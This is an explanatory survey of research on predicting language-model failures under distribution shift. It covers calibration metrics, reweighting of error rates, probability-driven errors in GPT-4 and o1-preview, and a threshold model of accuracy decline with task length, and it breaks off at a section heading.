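# How well known error patterns of language models predict failures in new settings

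## What does it mean to predict a model's failures in an untested setting?

Large language models are programs that learn from very large collections of text and produce new text, such as answers, summaries, program code and commands to other software. Researchers study their mistakes mostly by running them on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with known answers, and some patterns have become familiar. Models tend to fail more often on kinds of task that rarely occur in their training text, on questions whose correct answer is an unlikely piece of text, on problems that take many steps, and on items that require a lot of knowledge or reasoning. Most real use, however, involves material that no benchmark contains. Whether the familiar patterns also predict failures there is a separate question, and stating it precisely requires a few definitions.

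An *error regularity* is a repeatable relation between how often a model fails on a task or input and some property of that task or input, called a *factor*. For example, if a model misreads long documents more often than short ones, the factor is document length.

A single failure is much less informative than an error regularity, which gives an error rate for each value of a factor such as difficulty. If a model gives the wrong termination date for one contract, the contract may have been long, badly scanned or oddly worded, and one case is not enough to separate these explanations. An average score pools easy and hard cases, so it doesn't show how success varies with difficulty. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, give the example of DeepSeek-R1, which averages 79.8% on problems from an American mathematics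 competition. Someone who knows that average still can't make an informed estimate of the model's success on a particular problem, even if they know the problem is very easy or very hard.

### Four ways a setting can change

A *distribution shift* is a difference between the cases researchers used to fit or test a model (or a predictor of its failures) and the cases it is later applied to. Later cases are *in distribution* if they come from the same source as the earlier ones and *out of distribution* if they come from another source. An error regularity *transfers* when it still predicts failures after the shift.

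A law firm that has measured how often a model misreads termination dates in contracts could face a new setting in four ways. It may take on a client whose contracts are much longer, which changes the inputs but not the task. It may give the model a new task, such as comparing liability clauses. The vendor may replace the model with a newer one. Or the model and the task may stay the same while the environment changes, for example through the addition of a search tool, a different group of users, or another system prompt (the standing instructions that an operator places ahead of a user's message). Several of these changes often happen at once, which makes it hard to tell afterwards which one caused the errors.

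Researchers make finer distinctions. In *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP*, Hupkes, Giulianelli and colleagues (2022) reviewed 449 papers and sorted their 619 experiments by, among other things, the kind of shift and the stage of training or testing at which it enters. The law firm's new client is roughly a case of what is usually called *covariate shift*, in which the mix of inputs changes but the relation between an input and its correct answer stays the same.

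Their classification concerns the gap between a model's training data and its test data. Predicting failures adds another gap, between the cases used to fit the predictor and the cases it is applied to, so a question can be new to the predictor but ordinary for the model. For this reason, Fu, Ye and colleagues (2023) preferred the terms "seen" and "unseen" tasks in *Estimating Large Language Model Capabilities without Labeled Test Data*. Their predictor had results for some datasets and none for others, but the language models had received no special training on any of them.

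Seemingly trivial changes to a model's environment can matter. In *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift*, Doula and Mühlhäuser (2026) kept the models and questions fixed. They varied only the numerical precision at which the model runs, which operators lower to save memory, and the temperature, which controls how strongly the model favours its likeliest answers. They studied conformal prediction, a method that returns a set of candidate answers and adjusts the cutoff for entry so that the set contains the right one at a chosen rate, here 90%. On MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test, the sets from eight models contained the right answer 90.2% of the time on average when calibration and use shared the same settings. When the settings differed, the average fell to 63.9%, and the worst case was 50.8%. For other models and datasets, the same sort of mismatch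 did little harm or made the sets too cautious. All eight models were small, so the exact figures may not carry over to larger ones.

### Four things one might predict

"Predicting failures" can mean forecasting a model's average accuracy on new questions, how several models will rank on them, whether a model will answer a particular question correctly, or how often a rare behaviour will occur. A method can be good at one of these and poor at another. If every model scores ten points lower on a new test, a forecast that reuses the old scores will rank the models correctly but overestimate each model's accuracy by ten points.

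Robotics gives an example of the difference between predicting a failure rate and predicting a single failure. *VLA-Scope* (2026) tests failure prediction for models that turn camera images and everyday-language instructions into robot movements. Knowing the kind of shift, such as a moved camera or a changed layout, helped predict how often runs failed, but was not enough to tell whether a given run would fail. By the sixtieth step, the risk score had crossed its alarm level in 542 of the 649 runs that eventually failed, but also in 381 of the 751 that succeeded.

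Rare behaviour is hard to predict because a test may not include a single instance of it. If a model does something harmful in one conversation out of 10,000, a test of 1,000 independent conversations will miss it about nine times in ten. Average accuracy also reveals little about rare failures. In *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, an economic model of uneven performance, Gans (2026) recommends reporting the rate of rare but serious failures alongside the average score. He would treat TruthfulQA, whose 817 questions target common misconceptions, as a measure of such failures and exclude it from the general average.

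### Scoring predictions about single items

Item-level predictors usually give each item a probability of success before the model answers. Researchers then score these probabilities in two ways.

*AUROC* (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the chance that a randomly chosen success received a higher score than a randomly chosen failure, with ties counting as half. A value of 1 is perfect, and 0.5 is no better than guessing. *Calibration error* is the average gap between predicted success probabilities and observed success rates. To compute it, one sorts the items into bins by predicted probability and averages the gaps across bins, weighting each bin by its number of items. Zhou and colleagues use ten bins of equal width.

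Suppose a predictor gives five items a 0.9 chance of success, and the model gets four right. It gives five others a 0.3 chance, and the model gets one right. With five successes and five failures, there are 25 ways to pair a success with a failure. The success has the higher score in 16 pairs, the two tie in eight, and the failure has the higher score in one. Ties count half, so AUROC is (16 + 4) / 25 = 0.80. The predicted and actual success rates are 0.9 and 0.8 in the first group and 0.3 and 0.2 in the second, so the average calibration gap is 0.10.

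| Predictor | Score for the group with 4 of 5 right | Score for the group with 1 of 5 right | AUROC | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.80 | 0.10 |
| Every score halved | 0.45 | 0.15 | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| Average score for every item | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0 |

Halving every score doesn't change the order of the items, so AUROC stays the same, but the probabilities are now much too low. If we instead predict the model's average accuracy for every item, the predictions are perfectly calibrated, because the model got half the items right and every prediction is 0.5. But all 25 pairs of a success and a failure are tied, and each tie counts as half a point, so AUROC is 0.5. Any other average, such as 79.8%, would also give an AUROC of 0.5, because a constant can't rank one item above another. Zhou and colleagues make this point about average accuracy, though they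 grant that it helps to some extent in choosing between systems. They add that it is well calibrated only in distribution. For example, if the model gets only two of the next ten items right, the constant 0.5 has a calibration error of 0.3.

The halved predictor is an invented case, but something like it happens after real shifts. *CorrectGuard* (2026) tests models that estimate whether a security guardrail, a filter placed around an AI system, has made the right decision. On 13 datasets not used for fitting, AUROC was high throughout, but the lowest calibration error was 0.206, a gap of about 20 percentage points. (AUROC is undefined when every outcome is the same, so its average covers only datasets with both right and wrong decisions.) *CALIBER* (2026), which trains language models to state their confidence, reports a related trade-off on unfamiliar question sets, where some rival methods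 separated right from wrong answers slightly better but were less well calibrated.

How accurate the predicted probabilities of error need to be depends on their use. A firm that wants to send the riskiest tenth of its contracts to a lawyer only needs to rank the contracts by risk, but it needs accurate probabilities if it has to tell a client how many errors to expect.

### Carrying known error rates over to a new mix

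The simplest way to turn an error regularity into a forecast is to keep the measured error rates and change the mix of cases:

error in the new setting = the sum, over all values of a factor, of (share of cases with that value in the new setting) × (error rate at that value)

Suppose the law firm measured an error rate of 5% on short contracts and 40% on long ones. If a tenth of the contracts are long, the overall error rate is 0.9 × 5% + 0.1 × 40% = 8.5%. If half of the new client's contracts are long, it is 0.5 × 5% + 0.5 × 40% = 22.5%. The overall rate is more than two and a half times as high, even though the model's error rate for each contract length hasn't changed.

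Survey statisticians call this poststratification, and machine-learning researchers use a close relative called importance weighting. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) uses poststratification to generalize from sampled web pages to a whole crawl of the web, and lists knowledge of the crawl's composition, which supplies the shares, as a requirement. For benchmarks, Gans proposes the same formula with shares from usage logs. He illustrates the need for it with a bridge whose spans alternate between 2 and 8 metres. The average span is 5 metres, but 80% of a walker's distance is on the long spans, so the average weighted by distance is 6.8 metres. A benchmark that counts every subject equally can similarly understate how often a model fails in use if people give the model more work in the subjects where it is weak.

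*Persona-Augmented Benchmarking* (2025) rewrites benchmark questions in different writing styles. Whether a rewrite succeeds depends on the question's difficulty, so the rewritten set can end up with too many easy questions. To correct this, the paper groups questions by difficulty and restores each group's original share of the set.

Reweighting gets harder when there are several factors to track. *Mandoline* (Chen, Goel et al., 2021) lets users write short rules, such as "contains the word *not*", that sort items into slices, and then reweights by slice instead of comparing whole texts. When the slices fully captured the shift, the estimation error was up to three times smaller than with standard importance weighting.

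Now suppose that half of the new client's contracts are indeed long, but the error rate on the long ones is 60%. The total is 0.5 × 5% + 0.5 × 60% = 32.5%, ten percentage points above the forecast. The firm had the right shares and did the sum correctly, so the mistake was in the error rates it assumed.

This could happen if the old 40% was an average over equal numbers of clean long documents, with 20% errors, and scanned long documents, with 60%. The new client sends only scans, and nobody had recorded scan quality. The forecast assumed that the error rate at each value of the factor stays fixed and that the firm has measured every factor that matters. Here the rate for long documents changed because of scan quality, which the firm had not measured. Rates can also change when the documents have no hidden property, for instance because the vendor has changed the model.

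Chen and colleagues state both conditions for their method. The relation between input and correct answer must not change, and the estimate is biased if a relevant property shifts and the user has not modelled it. *Adapting to Latent Subgroup Shifts via Concepts and Proxies* (2022) derives the error that remains when someone adjusts for the observed inputs but the share of an unobserved subgroup changes. More data of the same kind will not remove this error, but one can bound it by assuming a limit on the strength of the unmeasured factor. If the firm has never tested a contract of more than fifty pages and the new client sends some of five hundred, the firm also has no error rate to multiply by for those contracts.

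The assumption that error rates stay fixed is most plausible when only the inputs change. If the task changes, length may do more or less harm, for example when a model compares clauses instead of finding dates. A new model has its own error rates, which someone must measure or have grounds to infer.

### What counts as a fair test

A fair test of a prediction requires a forecast fixed before the results are known, whether they come from a held-out dataset or a newly released model. Otherwise, researchers have too much freedom to choose how to analyze them. *Can Large Language Models Represent Urban Publics?* (2026) compares language models with human respondents in a housing experiment, using equal weights registered in advance. On the main contrast, between owners and renters, the gap between people and the closest model was 0.044. Weighting by the observed composition of the human sample,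 which is also a reasonable choice, raised the gap to 0.114. The paper treats this second weighting only as a robustness check because it was introduced afterwards.

*Perturbation-Based Epistemic Uncertainty for Failure Detection in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) takes the same approach with robots. It sets an alarm threshold on standard tasks, then applies it to altered versions of those tasks without using any runs from them to adjust it.

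The forecast also has to beat a naive baseline, a prediction that takes almost no knowledge or effort. For average accuracy, the baseline could be the mean over tasks already tested. For a ranking, it is the old ranking. For single items, it is the same prediction for every item, such as *CorrectGuard*'s baseline, which labels every guardrail decision correct.

A stricter test compares the prediction with an estimate from a small sample of labelled answers in the new setting. Fu and colleagues used confidence scores from 2022 and 2023 models to predict their accuracy on unseen datasets. The method beat every baseline in eight of twelve settings, and its predictions were on average about as accurate as estimates from 40 labelled examples per task. This is useful when labels are expensive, but anyone who can easily check 40 answers might as well do that instead.

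Reweighting can predict a model's performance less accurately than simply assuming no change. Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift*, tested both methods on a classifier (not a language model) that predicts which customers will leave a music streaming service. They estimated its F1 score, an accuracy measure between 0 and 1. When only the mix of users changed, reweighting was off by 0.01 on average and the no-change assumption by 0.12. Then they simulated a data fault that recorded zero activity for a random half of the users. Many of these users were in fact active, so a recorded zero no longer reliably indicated inactivity. Reweighting treated them as customers about to leave and was off by 0.16, against 0.09 for assuming no change. With both changes at once, the error was 0.11 for reweighting and 0.06 for assuming no change.

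## Do models keep failing on rare tasks and improbable answers?

Researchers usually find error patterns by running a model on many items and looking for what the failures have in common. A pattern found that way may hold only for that model and those items. In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) instead started from how developers train language models, predicted which tasks and answers would cause trouble, and then tested those predictions.

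### Deriving errors from the training objective

Language models get most of their training from predicting the next word of text from the internet, which is called autoregression. At each position, the model assigns a probability to every word in its vocabulary, and training then adjusts the model to give the actual next word a higher probability. McCoy and colleagues left out of their analysis a later, shorter phase in which the model learns to follow instructions.

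The simplest of their three predictions is that a model should do better on tasks that are common in internet text than on rare ones, even if the rare ones are no harder in themselves. This is because a neural network usually gets better at a task as it sees more examples of it.

The prediction about output probability takes more explaining. When a model answers, it in effect looks for the output that is most probable given the input. By Bayes' rule, a basic law of probability, that is the output with the highest value of

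P(input | output) × P(output)

The first term measures how well a candidate answer fits the question. The second is the candidate's probability as text, regardless of the question. On a deterministic task, each input has exactly one right answer, so the first term is zero for every other candidate and the second term should make no difference. But a model learns the first term from examples and rarely gets it exactly right. It gives some wrong answers a small positive value, and one of these can score higher than the right answer if it is much more probable as text.

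One of their test sentences shows how this could happen. The researchers gave GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, the sentence "Are they now building a bridge of their owl?" in rot-13, a cipher that moves every letter 13 places along the alphabet. GPT-4 decoded the last word as "own". In the cipher, "owl" becomes "bjy" and "own" becomes "bja". Suppose (the numbers are invented) that the model has learned the cipher almost perfectly, and gives "bjy" a probability of 0.9 if the word is "owl" and 0.01 if it is "own", but that "own" is 1,000 times as likely as "owl" at the end of that sentence. Multiplying these gives "owl" a score of 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 and "own" a score of 0.01 × 1,000 = 10, so the model writes "own". If it knew the cipher perfectly, the 0.01 would be 0 and "owl" would score higher, however odd the sentence. McCoy and colleagues claim only that models should behave as if they did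 this calculation, not that they carry it out internally.

They expected input probability to matter too, but less than output probability. A model has probably seen the coded form of "time" more often than the coded form of "emit", so it may handle "time" better. But this only helps when the task depends on something the model must have learned about that particular input. Output probability matters whenever the model is at all uncertain about the answer, which they expected to be common.

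### What a derivation adds to a list of failures

Deriving predictions from the training objective fixes the relevant property and the direction of its effect in advance, as a fair test requires. Someone who starts from a list of failures can instead pick whichever shared property fits best. The derivation also gives a reason to expect the same pattern in any other system trained mostly on next-word prediction. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (Ku, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) defends this starting point, arguing that researchers understand little of what goes on inside a model but understand its training objective well, because people defined it.

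The derivation also leads to tests that few people would otherwise think to run. An ordinary rot-13 benchmark would encode sentences from newspapers or websites and check whether the model can decode them. Nearly all the answers would be probable sentences, so a model could score highly and still fail on improbable ones.

The derivation also implies that accuracy at counting should depend on how often people write the number that is the answer, and not only on the length of the list, as most people might guess. Ku and colleagues report that GPT-4 counted the letters in a list correctly 97% of the time when the answer was 30 and 17% of the time when it was 29. Over lists of every length from 1 to 100, McCoy and colleagues found that GPT-4's accuracy correlated more strongly with the number's frequency in web text than with its size. The rank correlations were 0.88 and 0.76 for counting characters,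 and 0.84 and 0.70 for counting words.

The derivation predicts that X is harder than Y but not by how much, so it doesn't supply the error rates that the law firm from the previous section would need for its forecast. The first round of evidence is also weakened because the predictions and the tests appeared in the same paper, so readers have to trust that the predictions came first. Testing the predictions on a model released after publication avoids this problem.

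### Results on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4

McCoy and colleagues tested GPT-4 and its predecessor GPT-3.5 on eleven tasks, most of which a short fixed procedure can solve. They needed tasks on which the models would make some mistakes, so they chose unusual ones.

To vary output probability, they took 100 sentences from the news site Global Voices, replaced some words with unlikely but grammatical ones, and then shuffled the words. "Are they now building a bridge of their own?" became "Are dogs yet climbing a jungle of their own?" and then "Are their jungle of dogs a yet climbing own?" To vary task frequency, they paired common tasks with rare ones that require the same kind of steps. One pair was Pig Latin, a children's code that moves the opening consonants of a word to its end and adds "-ay", and an invented code that adds "-uv" instead.

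These are some of GPT-4's accuracies:

| Factor | Task | Common or probable case | Rare or improbable case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output probability | Decode rot-13 | 51% | 13% |
| Output probability | Restore a reversed sentence | 97% | 53% |
| Output probability | Decode Pig Latin | 83% | 28% |
| Output probability | Form an acronym that spells a word | 76% | 67% |
| Task frequency | Join the first letters of words, or the second letters | 76% | 3% |
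| Task frequency | Sort words alphabetically, or in reverse | 80% | 32% |
| Task frequency | Multiply by 9/5 and add 32, or by 7/5 and add 31 | 33% | 0% |
| Task frequency | Encode in Pig Latin, or in the "-uv" code | 39% | 13% |
| Input probability | Encode in rot-13 | 21% | 11% |
| Input probability | Give a public figure's birthday | 99% | 23% |

The size of the effect varies widely between tasks. When the correct output was improbable, GPT-4 scored nine points lower on acronyms and 55 points lower on Pig Latin, and the derivation can't be used to predict which task will show the larger drop.

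GPT-4's results on ciphers suggest that rare tasks are not simply harder. It decoded 82% of sentences with a shift of one letter and 76% with a shift of three, but only 2% with a shift of two. A shift of one is the obvious textbook example and Julius Caesar used a shift of three, so both appear often in text about codes. Sorting provides a further check. Web text mentions alphabetical order about 150 times as often as reverse alphabetical order, but ascending and descending order are about equally common for numbers. GPT-4 sorted numbers almost equally well in both directions, with 82% and 80% accuracy.

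The researchers could also predict which wrong answers would appear. When they changed one word in each sentence, such as "own" to "owl", both models produced the more probable original more often than the correct, altered sentence. With a shift of ten, a cipher that GPT-4 had barely learned, some outputs had almost no connection to the input. One was the opening of Hamlet's "To be or not to be" speech. The formula implies this, because the less a model has learned about how input and output relate, the more the second term determines its output.

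Other results fit this pattern less well. Rot-13 is by far the most common of these ciphers, yet GPT-4 did worse on it than on shifts of one and three. The frequency counts come from public collections of web text, which may differ from what OpenAI used. Input probability had no significant effect when GPT-4 reversed sentences, encoded Pig Latin or formed acronyms, and its effects on counting were inconsistent in direction. It mattered a lot for birthdays, which the model can only recall from memory. Some errors had a different cause. GPT-4 once decoded "decision" as "decryption", apparently because the instructions had mentioned a cipher. "Decryption" is the rarer word, so output probability alone would have favoured the right answer.

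The researchers also noticed, but did not test systematically, that GPT-4 reversed sentences much better in its chat window than through the programming interface they used for the experiments.

McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) added Claude 3, Llama 3 and Gemini 1.0, from three other companies, in a journal version, *Embers of autoregression show how large language models are shaped*. They reported that the models were again sensitive to probability in the predicted ways. The pattern therefore didn't depend on one company's training methods. But all five models had learned mainly by next-word prediction, the condition under which the derivation predicts the pattern.

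### The retest on a reasoning model

OpenAI released o1-preview in September 2024. After training it on next-word prediction, OpenAI used reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts, to train it to work through a problem in a chain of thought before answering. If the errors came from next-word prediction, this extra training might reduce or remove them. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) tested this in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* by repeating part of the original experiments, leaving out the tasks with the largest datasets because the model was expensive to run.

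The prediction that models do better when the correct output is more probable held on all four tasks tested: decoding shift ciphers, Pig Latin, reversing sentences, and swapping "a", "an" and "the" with the words before them. On the ciphers, o1-preview decoded 92% of the most probable sentences and 47% of the least probable, a gap of 45 percentage points, compared with 38 for GPT-4.

GPT-4 got 49% of the probable sentences and 87% of the improbable ones wrong, while o1-preview got 8% and 53% wrong. The newer model still made more errors on improbable sentences than on probable ones, but a forecast based on GPT-4's error rates would have greatly overestimated o1-preview's errors on both.

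Across five pairs of common and rare tasks, o1-preview had similar accuracy on the common and rare versions. In one pair, it joined the first letters of words (the common task) correctly 100% of the time and the second letters (the rare task) 99.9% of the time, compared with 76% and 3% for GPT-4. But when accuracy is this close to 100%, there is no room for a gap to appear, so these scores can't show whether the rare task is still harder for the model.

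McCoy and colleagues therefore made two of the tasks harder. For sorting, they used lists in which every word begins with "i", so the model has to compare at least the second letters. o1-preview was substantially better at putting these lists in alphabetical order than in reverse order. They also compared rot-13 with the much rarer shift of 12. The model did about equally well on both ciphers when the answer was a probable sentence, but better on rot-13 when the answer was less probable. A tester who had used only probable sentences would have concluded that the cipher's rarity no longer mattered.

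The number of tokens (words and word fragments) that o1-preview used gave a second measure of difficulty. OpenAI hid the model's chain of thought from users but reported its length. On all four output-probability tasks, o1-preview tended to use more tokens when the answer was improbable. It also used far more on second-letter acronyms than on first-letter ones, and more on the rare cipher than on the common one, although its accuracy was almost the same on both versions of each task.

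Extra tokens on easy items predicted errors on harder ones for ciphers but not for sorting. The rare cipher took more tokens on easy items and had lower accuracy once the answers became improbable. The two sorting tasks used almost the same number of tokens on easy lists, but an accuracy gap appeared when the lists got harder.

The prediction about output probability held, and the one about task frequency held in a weaker form, only on difficult items. The retest didn't cover input probability, so it leaves open whether a reasoning model is sensitive to it.

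McCoy and colleagues suggest two ways that probability could still affect a model's answers. A model writes its chain of thought word by word, and earlier work had found probability effects in such chains. It may also choose between several lines of reasoning partly by how plausible their answers seem. They mention components that run program code as one possible remedy. A model that decodes a cipher by running a short program doesn't have to rely on its estimate of which letter comes next, so adding such a tool could change the error pattern even if the model stayed the same.

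### Altered tasks and rare numbers

Two other research groups reached compatible results with different material. In *Reasoning or Reciting?* (2023), Wu and colleagues compared the usual versions of tasks with altered ones. For example, models had to predict what Python code would do, first under Python's real rule that list positions start at 0, then under the false assumption that they start at 1. According to McCoy and colleagues, the models reliably did worse on the altered versions.

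This could mean that models struggle whenever a task departs from its default version. McCoy and colleagues regard that pattern as a special case of task frequency, and they have some evidence from tasks with no default. Among formulas that multiply a number and then add another, GPT-4 did far better on the one that converts Celsius to Fahrenheit. Pig Latin speakers disagree on what to add to words that begin with a vowel, and GPT-4's accuracy at encoding the variants found in web text rose with their frequency, from 23% to 42%.

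The other study, by Razeghi and colleagues in 2022, found that models did much better at arithmetic and similar problems when the numbers involved were common in the training text. This effect of input probability was apparently large, whereas most of the input effects in the 2023 experiments were small or absent. The reason may be that the models had partly memorized sums with common numbers. McCoy and colleagues similarly conjecture that GPT-4 may have memorized the rot-13 forms of particular words instead of learning the rule.

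Applying any of this to an ordinary task requires deciding what counts as the task and how often it occurs in internet text. That is feasible for ciphers, which have searchable names. It is harder for a task like comparing the liability clauses in two contracts. The count depends on whether one includes only legal comparisons or every text that compares two documents, and searching for a phrase would miss most examples.

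The description of a task can matter too. GPT-4 applied the temperature formula significantly better when the instructions mentioned Celsius and Fahrenheit, although the arithmetic was the same. This might be because the words connected the problem to the context in which it appeared in the training data. But accuracy also rose when the researchers added a sentence telling the model only that it had to return an answer based on an input, and task frequency doesn't explain that.

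### Predicting single errors from surprising text

In *From Input Perception to Predictive Insight*, Mi, Villavicencio and Moosavi (2025) later tried to use input probability to predict errors on individual questions. Models had to decide whether an expression in a sentence was literal or figurative, and handle related problems such as recognizing that "Washington" can mean the US government. The researchers tested seven small open models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training).

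The main measure is *surprisal*, the negative base-2 logarithm of the probability that the model gives to a word in its context. A word with a probability of one half has a surprisal of 1 bit, and a word with a probability of 1 in 1,024 has a surprisal of 10 bits. Other measures track how uncertain the model was at each position and how much each word helped it predict the next. Two small classifiers learned to predict from these values whether the model would answer wrongly. The method needs only the question, so it can predict an error before the model has written anything.

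In many cases it did better than simpler measures such as the average probability of the sentence, which detected no errors on the metaphor datasets for several of the larger models. Measuring surprisal at the idiom or metaphor itself also helped for those models. An average over the whole sentence can hide one very surprising phrase.

Most of the scores look less impressive next to a naive baseline that predicts an error on every question. Mi and colleagues report F1 on a scale from 0 to 100. F1 combines the share of errors that a predictor catches with the share of its error predictions that are correct. The baseline catches every error, and the share of its predictions that are correct equals the model's error rate, e. Its F1 is therefore 100 × 2e / (1 + e).

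Qwen2.5-7B answered only 5.5% of the "Washington" questions correctly, so a constant alarm that flags every answer as wrong would score 97.2, the same as the version of the method that uses whole-sentence measures. For Llama-3.1-8B on idioms, the constant alarm would score about 46, and the method scored between 28 and 50 depending on the version. For Qwen2.5-14B on one of the metaphor datasets, the constant alarm would score about 50, and the method scored between 1 and 35. The method's clearest gain was for Llama-3.2-3B on idioms, where it scored 75 to 80 against the constant alarm's 61, but a classifier that used only the sentence's average log probability also reached 75 to 76.

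A predictor that labels every answer an error can get a high F1 score, so these comparisons don't prove that surprisal is uninformative. AUROC would be a fairer measure, because such a predictor would score only 0.5. The larger gap in the evidence is that every test was in distribution, since the classifiers were trained on 80% of each dataset and tested on the remaining 20%. We don't yet know whether a classifier trained on idioms would detect errors on metaphors, or on anything else.

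### Evidence from newer models

No published study appears to repeat the original experiments on a model from 2025 or 2026, although one may well exist. The nearest recent evidence is *Counting as a Minimal Probe of Language Model Reliability* (Dai and Fan, May 2026), which tested more than 100 model variants on counting repeated symbols in longer and longer lists. Each model counted reliably up to some limit and then failed abruptly.

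Past that limit, the wrong answers clustered on round numbers. The most common guess was 500, and multiples of 10 and 100 appeared especially often. Claude Sonnet 4.6, for example, gave answers such as 500, 1,000 or 2,000 even when the true count was far from those values.

This resembles how GPT-4 produced famous quotations in 2023 when given unfamiliar ciphers. In both cases the model seems to have lost track of the input and written common text instead. That link is an inference, however. Dai and Fan attribute the failure to a limited supply of internal states, which a model uses like fingers for counting, and they didn't test whether output probability plays a part. Both explanations could be true, since running out of internal states could determine when a model starts guessing and output probability could determine what it guesses.

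Their results also suggest that a useful retest of current models would compare round numbers with less common ones near the longest lengths each model can count reliably. A model that counts both 29 and 30 reliably can show little of the gap that GPT-4 showed between them. Similarly, o1-preview had trouble with the rare sorting task only when the lists were harder.

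## Do failures grow predictably with the length of a task?

A longer task gives a model more chances to go wrong. The simplest forecast treats the task as a chain of *n* steps and assumes that the model gets each one right with probability *p*, whatever happened on the steps before. The task succeeds only if every step does, so

probability of success = pⁿ

If p, the chance of getting each step right, is 0.99, the model succeeds on 90% of tasks with 10 steps and 37% of tasks with 100. Raising p to 0.999 cuts the error rate per step to a tenth and gives about the same success rates on tasks ten times as long (100 and 1,000 steps). A new model that looks barely better on single steps could therefore be far better on long tasks.

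Real tasks often violate the assumptions. A model that checks its work can repair mistakes. If it repairs nine out of ten, an error rate of 1% per step effectively falls to 0.1%, and the success rate on a 100-step task rises from 37% to 90%.

Steps also differ in difficulty. Suppose a task has 99 steps that each succeed with probability 0.999 and one that succeeds half the time. The whole task then succeeds 45% of the time, although putting the average step accuracy into the formula gives 55%. Adding another 99 easy steps would lower success only to 41%, so the hard step matters much more than the length.

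Errors can also cluster in some runs. If a model misreads the instructions in a tenth of its runs and gets 10% of the steps wrong in those runs, but makes no mistakes in the others, its average error rate is 1% per step, as in the first example. Yet it completes about 90% of 100-step tasks instead of 37%.

The abrupt failures in Dai and Fan's counting experiments don't fit the formula either, since pⁿ falls steadily from the first step.

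### Noise that builds up to a threshold

*A model of errors in transformers* (Raju and Netrapalli, 2026) derives a curve that starts flat and then drops steeply. Transformers are the type of neural network behind nearly all current language models. The derivation covers tasks that have one right answer, use a small set of symbols such as digits, and repeat a simple operation. Adding two long numbers, for example, repeats a step that needs only one digit from each number and a carry.

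A transformer finds the digits it needs through *attention*, which assigns a weight to each earlier token and mixes their information in those proportions. Ideally, every irrelevant token would get a weight of zero. Raju and Netrapalli assume that the real model behaves like a hypothetical small transformer that solves the task perfectly, but with slightly wrong settings. With these settings, irrelevant tokens get a little weight. Longer problems contain more of these tokens, and since they come from a small set, their contributions can add up instead of cancelling out. The typical error then grows in proportion to the length, *c*.

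In this account, the model chooses the token closest to its internal result at each step. If the error in that result is small, the right token is still the closest and the error disappears. If the error exceeds a threshold, the model writes a wrong token. Accuracy is therefore the probability that the largest error in the answer stays below the threshold.

To calculate this probability, Raju and Netrapalli let the error point in *q* independent directions, roughly one for each plausible wrong token, and assume a bell curve for its size in each direction. They write the result with incomplete gamma functions, but an equivalent form is

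accuracy = P(χ²_q < q / (r × c²))

Here χ²_q is the sum of the squares of q independent standard normal variables, and *r* measures the noise per token. When q = 2, the formula simplifies to 1 − exp(−1 / (r × c²)). The table below uses this case with an invented noise rate of r = 1/10,000. It also includes independent steps for comparison, with p chosen to give the same accuracy at length 100.

| Length | Threshold model | Independent steps |
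|---|---|---|
| 25 | over 99.9% | 89% |
| 50 | 98% | 80% |
| 100 | 63% | 63% |
| 200 | 22% | 40% |
| 400 | 6% | 16% |

If the threshold model is right, a tester who stops at length 25 will see almost no errors and cannot tell whether the drop comes at 100 or 10,000. If the steps are independent, the same short tests contain enough errors to estimate p.

### Where the formula fits

Raju and Netrapalli tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek's R1, all of which reason in text before answering. They used about 200,000 prompts across eight tasks, usually with 200 samples per model at each length, and instructed the models not to write code. The tasks included reversing lists, multiplying a fixed four-digit number by increasingly long numbers, and repeatedly multiplying a number and adding to it.

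The formula matched the models' accuracy well in almost every case. It overestimated Flash's accuracy on short lists, and it failed completely for Gemini 2.5 Pro on ordinary addition, where accuracy varied erratically with length. Raju and Netrapalli suspected that Pro used different methods for numbers of different lengths, which would violate their assumption that a model uses a single procedure. They wrote a new prompt that avoided the word "addition" and told the model to split the numbers into digits, pair them up and carry. With this prompt, Pro's accuracy followed the formula.

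This supports their explanation, but it also makes the formula less useful for forecasting, because it's hard to know before testing a model whether it will use the same method at every length.

The good fits are also weaker evidence than successful forecasts would be. Raju and Netrapalli chose r and q separately for each curve and judged the formula against that same curve. A fair test would fit both parameters on shorter problems, including some where accuracy starts to drop, and predict accuracy on longer ones.

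The fits also don't establish the mechanism. If the errors partly cancel, their combined size typically grows with the square root of length instead of length itself. Raju and Netrapalli report that a model based on this assumption fits comparably well. They prefer the model with linear growth because it gives smaller values of q, which they can interpret as the number of plausible wrong tokens. But on the repeated multiply-and-add task, q was 13.9 for Flash and 1.0 for Pro, even though both had the same set of possible answers.

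### Do the fitted parameters carry over?

The noise rate r is easier to compare as a length. At a length of 1/√r, the average squared error reaches the threshold, and accuracy is somewhere around 55% to 70% for most of the fitted curves. These are the lengths implied by the published values of r:

| Task (unit of length) | Gemini 2.5 Flash | DeepSeek R1 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse a list (items) | 61 | 66 | 141 |
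| Repeatedly multiply and add (steps) | 102 | 45 | 132 |
| Tower of Hanoi (moves) | 62 | 34 | 115 |
| Add, ordinary prompt (digits) | 16 | 16 | formula fails |
| Add, method prescribed (digits) | 24 | 32 | 21 |
| Multiply by a four-digit number (digits) | 7 | 8 | 11 |

The parameters don't carry over from one task to another. Some of the variation comes from the units, since a digit in a multiplication problem involves more work than an item in a list. But the models also rank differently on different tasks. Flash handles more than twice as many steps as DeepSeek R1 on repeated multiplication and addition, but slightly fewer digits on multiplication.

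They don't carry over between prompts either. Raju and Netrapalli told Flash to convert the numbers to polynomials before multiplying, which labeled each digit with its position, and the corresponding length rose from 7 digits to 16. With that prompt, Flash was more accurate than Pro with the ordinary prompt.

The shape of the curve may transfer. Someone with a new repetitive task could assume a flat start followed by a steep drop, but would still have to test the model near the drop to find out where it is.

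### The "Illusion of Thinking" dispute

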